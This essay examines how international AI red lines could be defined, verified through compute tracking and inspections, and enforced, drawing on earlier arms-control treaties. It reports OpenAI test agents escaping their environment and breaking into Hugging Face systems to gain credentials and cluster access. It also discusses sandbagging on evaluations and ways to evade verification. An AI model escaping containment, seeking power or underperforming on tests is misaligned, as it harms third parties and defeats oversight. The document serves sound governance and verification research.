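# International AI red lines: how they could be defined, verified and enforced by the end of 2026

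## What the call asks for and how a red line can be worded

An AI red line is an internationally agreed ban on a use or behaviour of artificial intelligence that governments judge too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Common examples are bans on letting an AI system decide to launch a nuclear weapon and on building a system that can copy itself onto other computers without permission. The idea dates back to at least 2018, when hundreds of experts backed the Universal Guidelines for AI, which include a duty to shut down any system that people can no longer control.

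The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an open statement, set a deadline of the end of 2026 for international red lines. Its organisers were the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit in Paris; The Future Society, a non-profit that advises governments on AI; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the call on 22 September 2025 at the United Nations' 80th anniversary meeting. More than 200 individuals and 70 organisations had signed by then, including nine former heads of state or ministers and ten Nobel laureates, according to the launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The count has since passed 300 individuals and 90 organisations. The Chinese developer Z.ai is among the signatories, but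 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are not, although senior staff of these three companies signed in their own names.

The signatories want governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational" and have "robust enforcement mechanisms". The campaign's notes add that any later treaty should rest on a clear list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent body set up by the parties to oversee the treaty. The organisers do not endorse any specific red line. They leave the definitions to "scientific-diplomatic dialogues", so a government can welcome the call without accepting any particular limit.

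### Uses and behaviours

The campaign sorts its examples into two groups. A line on use restricts what people and organisations may do with AI. Its examples would prohibit:

- handing nuclear launch authority to an AI system
- weapons that kill without meaningful human control
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- systems that pose as human without disclosing what they are
- AI-generated child sexual abuse material and manipulative contact with minors
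- manipulating large populations with systems more persuasive than human experts.

A red line on behaviour restricts what the AI system itself may do or be able to do. The campaign's examples include offensive cyber agents, help with weapons of mass destruction, unauthorised self-replication or self-improvement, and systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of them.

A red line on use and a red line on behaviour can cover the same danger but impose different duties. The essay *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, on the OECD's AI policy website, gives the example of public surveillance. Under a line on use, nobody may deploy a system to track people in the street, even if the system is technically able to do it. Under a line on behaviour, the developer must build a system that refuses to track people this way even when its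 user orders it to, and must show before release that it refuses.

Two examples on the campaign's list do not fit their headings. The cyber example is listed under behaviours, but it would prohibit an "uncontrolled release", which is something a company does. The persuasion example is listed under uses, but it depends on how capable the system is. A drafter therefore cannot rely on the headings and has to specify who is bound and by what test.

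### Agreement on subjects, little in law

There is a fair amount of agreement on which subjects red lines should cover. The campaign held six workshops in five countries within six months, and reports that the same six domains came up at each: CBRN uplift (help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons), loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation, and children's safety. It says these domains surfaced "independently", which overstates the case because the same organisers were behind the series. One of the workshops was the Athens Roundtable, held in London in December 2025 with 76 experts from 16 countries. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) lists seven domains from that meeting. It combines manipulation and children's safety into one domain and adds two: autonomous control of critical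 infrastructure, and human rights and justice. The Future Society says the red lines in its report had notable support among participants, but not full consensus.

National law is a harder test of agreement. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the rules of the European Union and nineteen other places that host no developer of the most advanced models. (One of the five authors works at The Future Society.) They found 127 prohibitions, of which 90 forbid a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. None sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect. One concerns CBRN weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capability. The mapping excludes the United States and China, as well as defence and national security instruments, which may contain further bans.

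The texts differ widely on loss of control. Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates forbid AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people. New South Wales asks about limits on self-replication and real-time kill switches. India wants human approval for critical autonomous actions, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers not to proceed in some circumstances. None of the four shares a threshold or trigger with another. Most of the prohibitions are in areas where legislators could build on existing criminal or online safety law. Negotiators who want to forbid a dangerous capability would find almost no national text to copy.

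### What a drafter has to choose

The first choice in wording a red line is what to target, such as a use of AI or a capability. A ban on a use fits existing law, because courts and regulators already deal with people's conduct. About half the use bans that Schwab and colleagues found are binding, compared with a fifth of the capability bans. The weakness of a use ban is that an authority can act only after somebody has misused the system. In military settings it may not be able to act even then, because an inspector can hardly tell whether the officer who approved a strike weighed the decision or simply accepted the system's recommendation.

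Developers can test a model against a ban on a capability before release, but the ban needs a numerical threshold, and tests quickly become outdated. FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a July meeting of nearly 200 researchers and officials, lists benchmarks on which models have already overtaken the expert graders, and evaluations that use a fraction of the computing power of real deployment. A model may also perform differently when it detects a test, a problem known as sandbagging.

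Red lines that ban a behaviour come closest to what people fear, but their wording tends to be vague. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* uses "power-seeking" as an example of a behaviour that is hard to define. The term could arguably cover a persuasive answer, or an agent that acquires more computing power to finish a harmless task. The essay suggests specifying what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly unacceptable, then narrowing the grey area between them case by case. It offers one possible definition of power-seeking: an action that leaves the system with a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future".

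Training compute, the processing power used to make a model, is a proxy that avoids such puzzles because a developer knows the figure in advance. But it doesn't measure how dangerous the model is. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), while South Korea sets its threshold at 10^26 and adds two conditions, so a model between the two figures falls under the EU's rule but not South Korea's. Participants in Athens also warned that as training methods become more efficient, models below any fixed threshold will gain dangerous abilities.

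The next choice is between an absolute ban and one with an exception. By definition a red line holds under any circumstances, yet several of the campaign's examples prohibit something only when it happens without meaningful human control, disclosure or explicit human authorisation. One reason for such conditions is that a flat ban on software that copies itself would also cover evolutionary algorithms and routine backup tools. But exceptions can leave a ban with little effect. The Future Society reports that participants expected governments and companies to plead national security and to present superficial oversight as human control. Absolute bans have a different weakness in practice. Of the 39 in the middle-power study, 27 name no means of detecting a breach.

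Finally, the drafter has to decide whether the ban applies to development, deployment or both. The campaign's weapons example covers deployment, its switch-off example covers development, and its self-replication example covers both. Deployment is visible, and an evaluator can test the finished system beforehand. However, a deployment ban does not cover a system that a company runs only inside its own laboratory. A development ban does, but a developer usually cannot know what a model will be able to do until it exists. In practice, a development ban therefore needs tests during training and a duty to stop if the model fails one.

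### Lines that already exist in words

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest red line the two leading AI powers share, but it is narrow. The campaign cites it in support of a broader example, which also covers "critical command-and-control decisions". The leaders set no test for human control. A president with four minutes to accept or reject a machine's assessment would still formally be in control, and participants in Athens worried about decision time shrinking in this way.

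Scientists had gone further in March 2024. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, issued a *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* in Beijing with five lines: replication or improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and deception. The wording on replication is stricter than the campaign's because it requires "explicit human approval and assistance", so a person would have to take part as well as sign off. The deception line protects the other four by forbidding any system that consistently misleads its designers or regulators about whether it could cross them. Without such a rule, a clean test result means little. IDAIS also puts the burden of proof on developers.

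At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Twenty organisations signed, and 27 countries and the EU made a parallel statement about identifying such thresholds. Each company chooses its own threshold and judges its own mitigation. One of the strictest rules is in OpenAI's framework, which requires the company to "halt further development" of models above a "critical" level of cyber-offence capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. The rule covers development, which few government texts do, and states what must happen when a model crosses the threshold. But OpenAI defines the level, runs the tests and decides when the safeguards are adequate, and another company may define "critical" differently.

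Chemical weapons may be an easier place to start. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning them, began a list of possible AI misuse risks in a March 2026 report, and the campaign suggests that diplomats base red lines on such work. Several participants in Athens preferred to extend the existing weapons treaties to AI through court rulings, because they feared that a new treaty would be weaker. Both approaches still require someone to measure how much help from a model is too much. An uplift study does this by comparing what people achieve with the model and without it. Schwab and colleagues found such a test in only two of the provisions they mapped.

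### Rewriting one line

The campaign's example on self-replication would prohibit developing and deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Nearly every word needs a definition:

- "Capable": with which tools, and in how many attempts? A model that fails as a plain chatbot may succeed with a command line and a cloud account.
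- "Replicating": does it mean copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another machine, or also starting a second copy on the company's own servers, which happens all day? IDAIS includes the creation of new systems of similar or greater ability.
- "Themselves": the model alone, or the model with its tools, memory and instructions?
- "Significantly improving": developers already use AI to build the next model. Participants in Athens observed that any limit on this continuous process will look arbitrary.
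- "Explicit human authorization": whose, for which act, and valid for how long?

There is also a flaw in the grammar. A system that can copy itself with permission can, as a rule, copy itself without it, so once the ban attaches to capability the exception does no work. Replication and improvement also need different tests. One possible rewording, with illustrative numbers, splits them:

> (1) A developer may not release an AI system, or connect it to the internet, if in any of 300 test runs the system copies its weights to a computer outside the developer's control and starts a working copy there. An independent evaluator runs the test, with the tools that users and staff will have, and reports the result to the national regulator. (2) A developer may not let an AI system change its own weights, or start training another model with more than an agreed amount of compute, until a named employee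 has approved that run in writing. Each approval covers one run, and the developer is liable for any run without one.

The figure of 300 comes from simple statistics. If a system's true success rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no success in 300 independent runs would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A clean result therefore supports, with 95% confidence, a rate below 1%. This is weak assurance for a system that handles millions of tasks. An evaluator would need about three million clean runs to support a rate below one in a million. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in testing as in use, and that nobody is searching for the rare inputs that make it fail. People do search for such inputs, so the 300 runs should include deliberate attempts to find them.

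The rewording no longer forbids building a system that can replicate, because the evaluator needs a finished system to test. A system that persuades a person to copy it would also pass. The approval in rule (2) can still become a formality, though having a named employee decide on each run separately at least leaves a record that an inspector can read.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July and reached five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database and computing clusters. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in software shipped to users. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before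 Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the breach. OpenAI called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security.

Few people would hesitate to call this unacceptable. Whether it crossed a red line depends on the wording.

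| Wording | Breach? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The campaign's lines on use | No | They address people's misuse of AI; here the agents attacked during a company's own test |
| The campaign's cyber line: no uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | Doubtful | An escape may not be a "release", and a model-sharing platform may not be critical infrastructure |
| The campaign's self-replication line | Not on the break-in alone | Intrusion is not copying, although the agents reached clusters of the kind a self-copying system would need |
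| The campaign's termination line: no system that people cannot switch off at once | Doubtful | OpenAI could reply that it was able to stop the agents and did not see the need in time |
| IDAIS on cyberattacks causing "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | Arguable | The known harm looks limited, but the line covers what a system is "able to" do |
| IDAIS on power-seeking, with the OECD website's candidate definition | Yes | Credentials and access to clusters increased what the agents could do next |

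The red line on power-seeking is the vaguest, but once defined, it is the one most clearly breached. The campaign's cyber line is the most detailed, but it probably does not cover the Hugging Face break-in, because its drafters pictured an attacker using a released tool against a power grid. One of the Athens proposals would strictly limit outside models' access to sensitive datasets without specifying who must limit it, so read literally, it could put Hugging Face in breach for having been broken into.

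Small changes would close most of these gaps. The termination line concerns whether people can stop a system. A better one would require the developer to stop the system within a fixed number of hours of the first sign that an agent has left its test environment, and to tell the regulator. OpenAI would then have had to act on the earlier escapes, before the agents reached Hugging Face. The requirement would apply even if no one could prove serious harm.

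### Too vague, or too early

Critics object that the call asks for red lines without specifying any, so governments could agree on "red lines" in 2026 and still disagree about every specific one. Another worry is that a threshold set now may be wrong within a year and hard to change once it is in a treaty.

The organisers accept part of this. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads CeSIA and led the campaign with Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, told critics that concrete red lines were the next step and that he had run a workshop on them that same day. The campaign's examples now have some detail, notably on cyberattacks and children. On timing, the organisers answer that waiting leaves less technical and political room to act while the risk of cross-border harm rises. They cite forecasts, published by Google DeepMind in 2024, that AI systems could replicate and spread on the internet as early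 as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027. The essay on the OECD's website adds that AI regulators could set the standard first and leave developers to prove they meet it, just as nuclear regulators set the failure rate they will tolerate before the operator knows how to build a plant that meets it.

The nuclear comparison holds best where the forbidden event is easy to recognise, such as a meltdown or a working copy of a model on someone else's server. For self-replication, then, a government could commit to the prohibition now and revise the test every year. The comparison holds less well for mass manipulation. Participants in Athens could not settle what counts as "material" manipulation or how to prove that a system caused it, and a developer cannot demonstrate compliance with an undefined standard.

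## How compliance could be checked through computing power and inspection

A government that gives up a dangerous AI system will want evidence that its rivals have done the same. Most proposals for getting it start with computing power, or compute. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, calls compute one of the most promising ways to check on developers, chiefly because frontier AI cannot do without it. Compute is also harder to hide than algorithms and data, which fit on a few disks. A large training run needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, which fill large buildings with conspicuous cooling equipment and draw tens of megawatts.

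The chips also come from very few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and ASML alone makes the lithography machines. Electricity would be harder to police because so many industries use it.

### From registration to search

In *Proving the Negative*, an article for War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) uses the demanding example of a deal between the United States and China. They would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of compute and ban any such run that is undeclared or unmonitored. Checking a deal like this takes four steps.

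The parties begin by registering chips and data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech version. Each country reports where its AI chips are, inspectors visit and check a random sample, and cameras confirm that the chips stay where they are. New chips are easier to register because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. Millions of older chips are already in use, and there is no central record of them.

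Signal timing could also help to prove where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, assesses this method for enforcing US export controls. It judges the method affordable, but calls for physical inspections to follow up leads and warns of significant shortcomings. One weakness is that anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can have another chip answer in its place. One argument for starting with export controls, made in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), is that they would give governments practice.

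Developers then declare their large training runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that they submit the model's weights, training data, code and records of how heavily the chips were used, through technology that keeps the contents secret.

Next, the verifier has to establish that the declaration is true, that the declared run obeys the rule, and that the site's chips did no other substantial work. The verifier can check the last point by adding up chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours a day, and if declared work accounts for nearly all of them, too few remain for a forbidden run.

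Finally, someone has to search for undeclared chips. A cheater needs only one gap, so Baker and colleagues treat a system of checks as no stronger than its weakest part.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, and each could in principle cover every step. They consider only work that uses thousands of chips for several months.

**Security features inside the chips.** Secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, could make each chip sign a certificate for its work, stating for example that a certain model came from certain code and data. A stricter version would lock the chip so that it cannot run forbidden work, even at hidden sites. Confidential computing could let a verifier test the data without seeing it. This layer gives the most complete view of what chips compute, but the party under inspection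 owns the chips. Researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies, and manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after production. Limited versions of these features exist, but they would probably not withstand attacks by a determined state.

**Network taps** are devices on the cables between chips that would record a random sample of the traffic. The verifier would compare the sample with what the declared work should produce. Engineers could add some taps to existing servers, but a tap that captures everything the chips exchange would require redesigned networking hardware. The verifier would also need the key to read encrypted traffic. Taps are intrusive because they read the data itself, and they are at an early stage. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware firm Amodo describes a pilot on a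 single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot combines taps with recomputation, in which the verifier reruns part of the declared work and compares the results.

**Analog sensors** would record power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals, which reveal much less about what the chips are computing. If the chips draw more power than the declared work needs, something else is running. The method is imprecise, so small violations can go undetected, and good coverage might take millions of sensors.

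A November 2026 test gives some idea of how well sensors can detect forbidden AI training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded the current flowing into a GPU (the type of chip that does most AI work) for 23.4 hours and fitted a detector using only data from permitted work. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, even when the training was disguised in five different ways. It also caught all 188 episodes in which hidden training alternated with declared work, with a median delay of three seconds.

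It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a site with a sensor on each of 32,000 chips would produce about 3,600 false alarms an hour, so a verifier would have to combine many readings before sending inspectors. More seriously, an operator who secretly trains a model during the reference recording can cause the detector to classify training as normal. The detector may then miss hidden training without any sign of a fault, so inspectors would need to supervise that recording.

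Whistleblowers could expose any kind of violation, including a hidden site, without new technology. Many people work on frontier models. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. A formal programme could let employees see some of what their employer has declared, meet the verifier regularly in person and collect a reward for reporting a breach. This approach fails if the violators are few and loyal, and fewer people may need to know about a violation as AI takes over more of the work.

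**Interviews.** Verifiers would question staff within an agreed scope and look for inconsistencies. Interviews are as ready for use as whistleblower programmes, but their effectiveness depends on how well people lie. Baker and colleagues note that better lie detectors would help, but do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse the technology.

States can use national intelligence, including agents, intercepted communications and hacking, to check compliance without the other side's consent. This is the most adversarial layer of verification. It is available immediately, but its success rate is unknown and outsiders cannot easily check the evidence it produces.

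Three of the six layers rely on people, and these are not fully independent of one another, because a small, well-vetted team would weaken all three at once. They still protect the technical layers, since tampering with a chip design or a sensor requires accomplices who might talk.

### How ready the tools were in late 2026

Work on the technical layers sped up during 2026. Amodo reports that on 28 July leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing frontier development. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures.

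None of this amounts to a working system. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, concludes that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, surveyed the field in *Recent work on AI workload verification* and thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. In David's view, the new tools would allow the data centres to reopen.

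One shortcut is to check only that chips are used for inference (running finished models) and that the models are approved. This could support a complete pause in training, but Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying on it alone. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is harder, but it would let some training continue.

### How a fixed threshold erodes

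Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on cheating. They suggest that verification and enforcement together should make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. A worked example shows what this goal requires. Suppose the forbidden run uses 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), on chips that perform 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, at 40% utilisation:

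10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

About 32,000 chips would finish the run in 90 days. A cheater with 320 hidden chips would need about 25 years, 100 times as long. To meet the goal, the checks must leave a cheater with no more than 1% of the chips the run would normally use.

The calculation changes as technology improves. The table assumes 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second for a current chip, about the speed of each GPU in Nvidia's GB200 systems. After a tenfold gain in training efficiency, 10^25 FLOP produces the same capability as 10^26 did before.

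| Case | Chips for a 90-day run | Time with 320 hidden chips | Delay factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chip | 32,000 | 25 years | 100 |
| Current chip | 13,000 | 10 years | 40 |
| Original chip, tenfold efficiency gain | 3,200 | 2.5 years | 10 |
| Current chip, tenfold efficiency gain | 1,300 | 1 year | 4 |

After the efficiency gain, a developer may not need to cheat, because a run of 10^25 FLOP stays below the threshold, as participants in Athens warned. Negotiators could lower the limit to 10^25 FLOP, but verifiers would then have to find much smaller sites. The draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare already set thresholds for outright bans ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

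### Finding hidden chips

Satellites can only find sites far larger than 320 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a search would find most sites with at least about 10,000 H100s if nobody tried to hide them. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a small building. The coolers for 1,000 chips resemble those of a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. One image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

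In the worked example, a cheater with 10,000 original chips would finish the run in about 290 days, only three times as long as normal. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a cheater who tries hard to hide a facility could conceal 10,000 to 100,000 chips. With 100,000, the run would take a month.

This is why Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips from the factory instead of looking for buildings. Tracking also works better when training is distributed across several modest sites. Baker and colleagues would follow random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, and rely on whistleblowers to expose sites that satellites miss. Both approaches are convincing for future chips but weaker for those already sold. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace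 much of the remainder, but that would still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

A company can also hide a violation in a known data centre. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors check the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) argues that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. For a company with a million chips, that is 60,000 chips, nearly twice what the original run needs.

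### What compute cannot show

Even perfect accounting would leave many red lines unchecked:

- **Most lines on use.** The amount of compute does not reveal whether a police force is using AI for mass surveillance, or whether a human approves a nuclear launch. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, describes severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile AI devices such as weapons.
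- **Small specialised models.** A model for one military or biological task may need far less than thousands of chips. Baker and colleagues leave small-scale work out of scope, partly to limit government intrusion, and concede that a frontier model may be dangerous even when few copies are running.
- **Models whose weights are already public.** Anyone can copy and run them, and a chip registry cannot recall the copies.
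- **Capability added after training.** Further training or better tools can give a finished model new abilities at little cost. One draft agreement bans such additional training above 10^23 FLOP. The cheater with 320 original chips could do that much in nine days.

Research is another gap in verification. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that checks on monitored chips cannot rule out algorithmic progress in small secret data centres, where a cheater could find efficiency gains that reduce the computing power needed for the next forbidden run.

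### Testing by outside evaluators

A red line on behaviour requires an outside evaluator to test the model itself, as in the 300-run test for self-replication. Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties: making sure the evaluator has the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and designing tests that measure what matters.

Confidential computing could help with the first two. The developer and the evaluator would approve the test program in advance and run it in a sealed part of the chip. The developer would not see the questions, the evaluator would not see the weights, and only the result would come out. The evaluator could also confirm that the tested weights match those in use. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential evaluations with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, according to Baker and colleagues. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure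 enough to resist the most capable states.

Designing good tests is harder. A model may pass only because the evaluator missed the right prompt or because the model deliberately underperformed. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A pass also applies only to the version and tools tested, so a treaty would have to require new tests after every substantial change.

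Outside evaluators cannot test a model that a developer keeps secret. Compute checks help because evaluators can learn from a registered training run that a model exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot be continuous. The most demanding kind of audit, which combines short-notice visits with continuous monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

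### Secrets, spying and missing hardware

Companies fear for their trade secrets, since a verifier would need to examine a developer's weights and training methods, which are worth billions. Baker and colleagues propose a trusted cluster, a small computing site that both sides guard. The verifier supplies and secures the chips, while the developer controls what information leaves the building. If the only output is "pass" or "fail", little can leak, but inspectors have nothing to follow up. Human auditors who see intermediate results would find more violations, but they would also learn more of the developer's secrets.

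Governments also worry that sensors and taps could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. The proposed answer is to use simple, open designs that are identical for all parties, keep the devices off the internet and take random samples apart. Inspectors would have escorts, as they do in nuclear arms control. These precautions seem adequate for a power meter but are less reassuring for a tap that reads the traffic between chips, because a single undetected flaw could expose the model itself. A register of data centres could also serve as a list of military targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

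Finally, much of the hardware does not exist yet, and Scher and Thiergart accept that most of the methods they describe need years of development. They estimated at least two years for secure location checks built into chips, and one to two years to develop a secure add-on for existing chips, plus another year to produce and install it. They argue that physical access can often substitute for technology, and Baker and colleagues add that whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation. A government could therefore have a compute limit in force in 2027, but it would have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres and switch off chips whose work the inspectors could not check.

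## How a red line could be enforced, judged by three earlier treaties

When inspectors find a breach, someone else has to order the developer to stop, fine it, cut off its chips or put pressure on its government. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describes three levels of authority that would share this work. A treaty would give all countries the same rules, so that a company could not escape them by moving. National governments would license advanced systems, require safety audits and punish violations. An international technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would develop auditing methods and check compliance independently.

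The campaign cites older treaties as evidence that international red lines can work. Three of them took very different approaches to enforcement. The table also includes the Chemical Weapons Convention, as a contrast to the Biological Weapons Convention.

| Treaty | What it bans | Who checks | What can follow a breach | What induced states to join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (in force 1970) | Spreading nuclear weapons to states without them | IAEA inspectors | Referral to the UN Security Council | Access to nuclear power, a promise of disarmament, fewer nuclear neighbours |
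| Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | Making or keeping germs and toxins as weapons | Nobody | A complaint to the Security Council | Doubts about the weapons' military value, and few obligations |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | Making, keeping or using chemical weapons | A dedicated inspectorate | Loss of rights, sanctions, referral to the UN | Mutual disarmament and access to trade in listed chemicals |
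| Montreal Protocol (1989) | Making and consuming listed chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Members report data; scientists monitor the air | Help first, then warnings and loss of privileges | Trade limits on outsiders, money and extra time for poorer states |

### Nuclear weapons: good detection, slow punishment

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify. They may keep their weapons but must not pass them on or help others build them. All other members give up such weapons and accept IAEA inspections. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and every member promises to negotiate on disarmament. Members may supply nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-nuclear states only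 under inspection, so a state that refuses inspectors will struggle to build a nuclear power station.

The treaty does not define a nuclear weapon, but the IAEA's safeguards glossary sets a precise threshold for each material. This "significant quantity" is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts, and inspectors need to come more often when that time is shorter. The estimates are 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

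An AI treaty could copy this method. In the earlier example, a site with 100,000 chips would finish a forbidden training run in about a month, so inspectors would have to check it more than once a month. But the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, whereas 8 kg of plutonium will be as dangerous in twenty years as it is now.

Iraq showed that a state could hide nuclear work from inspectors. During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited the sites Iraq had declared while Iraq worked on enriching uranium elsewhere. The full programme came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council ordered far more intrusive inspections. The IAEA then began to check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct, and in 1997 it adopted a model protocol giving inspectors wider access. States have to accept the protocol separately, and some have not. Better inspection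 also left open who decides whether to use force. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq although IAEA inspectors had reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

The IAEA detected North Korea's violations years before the Security Council imposed sanctions. *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) recounts how the country began cutting IAEA seals and disabling cameras on 22 December 2002 and ordered the inspectors out five days later. The IAEA's board demanded cooperation on 6 January 2003. Four days later, North Korea announced it was leaving the treaty. Members must give three months' notice, but North Korea claimed that one more day was enough because it had suspended an earlier withdrawal just before it took effect. The IAEA referred the case to the Security Council in February 2003. The Council imposed its first sanctions in 2006, the year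 of North Korea's first nuclear test.

The treaty has still done much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* shows how widely inspections now apply. But the five official nuclear powers accept inspections only under voluntary agreements, at selected facilities. An AI agreement would need the reverse, with the most inspection in the United States and China, because they host the leading developers.

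### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids members to develop, produce or keep germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. This wording covers even organisms discovered after the convention opened for signature in 1972. It also makes breaches hard to prove, a difficulty that red lines on AI use share. The same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, so an inspector would have to judge what the owner intends.

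The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries. In the 1970s it secretly expanded its weapons programme behind a civilian organisation, Biopreparat, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from defectors, beginning with the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. The defectors' role supports the case for whistleblower programmes, but the case also shows how long a large group can keep a secret when the state punishes those who talk.

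In 1995 the convention's members began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the checks would not catch cheats but would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets. AI developers could make the same two objections about their model weights. The convention still has no inspectorate, and a complaint to the Security Council is a weak substitute. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council voted down its request for an investigation.

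The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a similarly broad ban with lists of specific chemicals that companies and governments must declare. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), visits private factories as well as military sites. According to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the OPCW has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, but none has ever done so. Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, but members did not suspend its voting rights until 2021.

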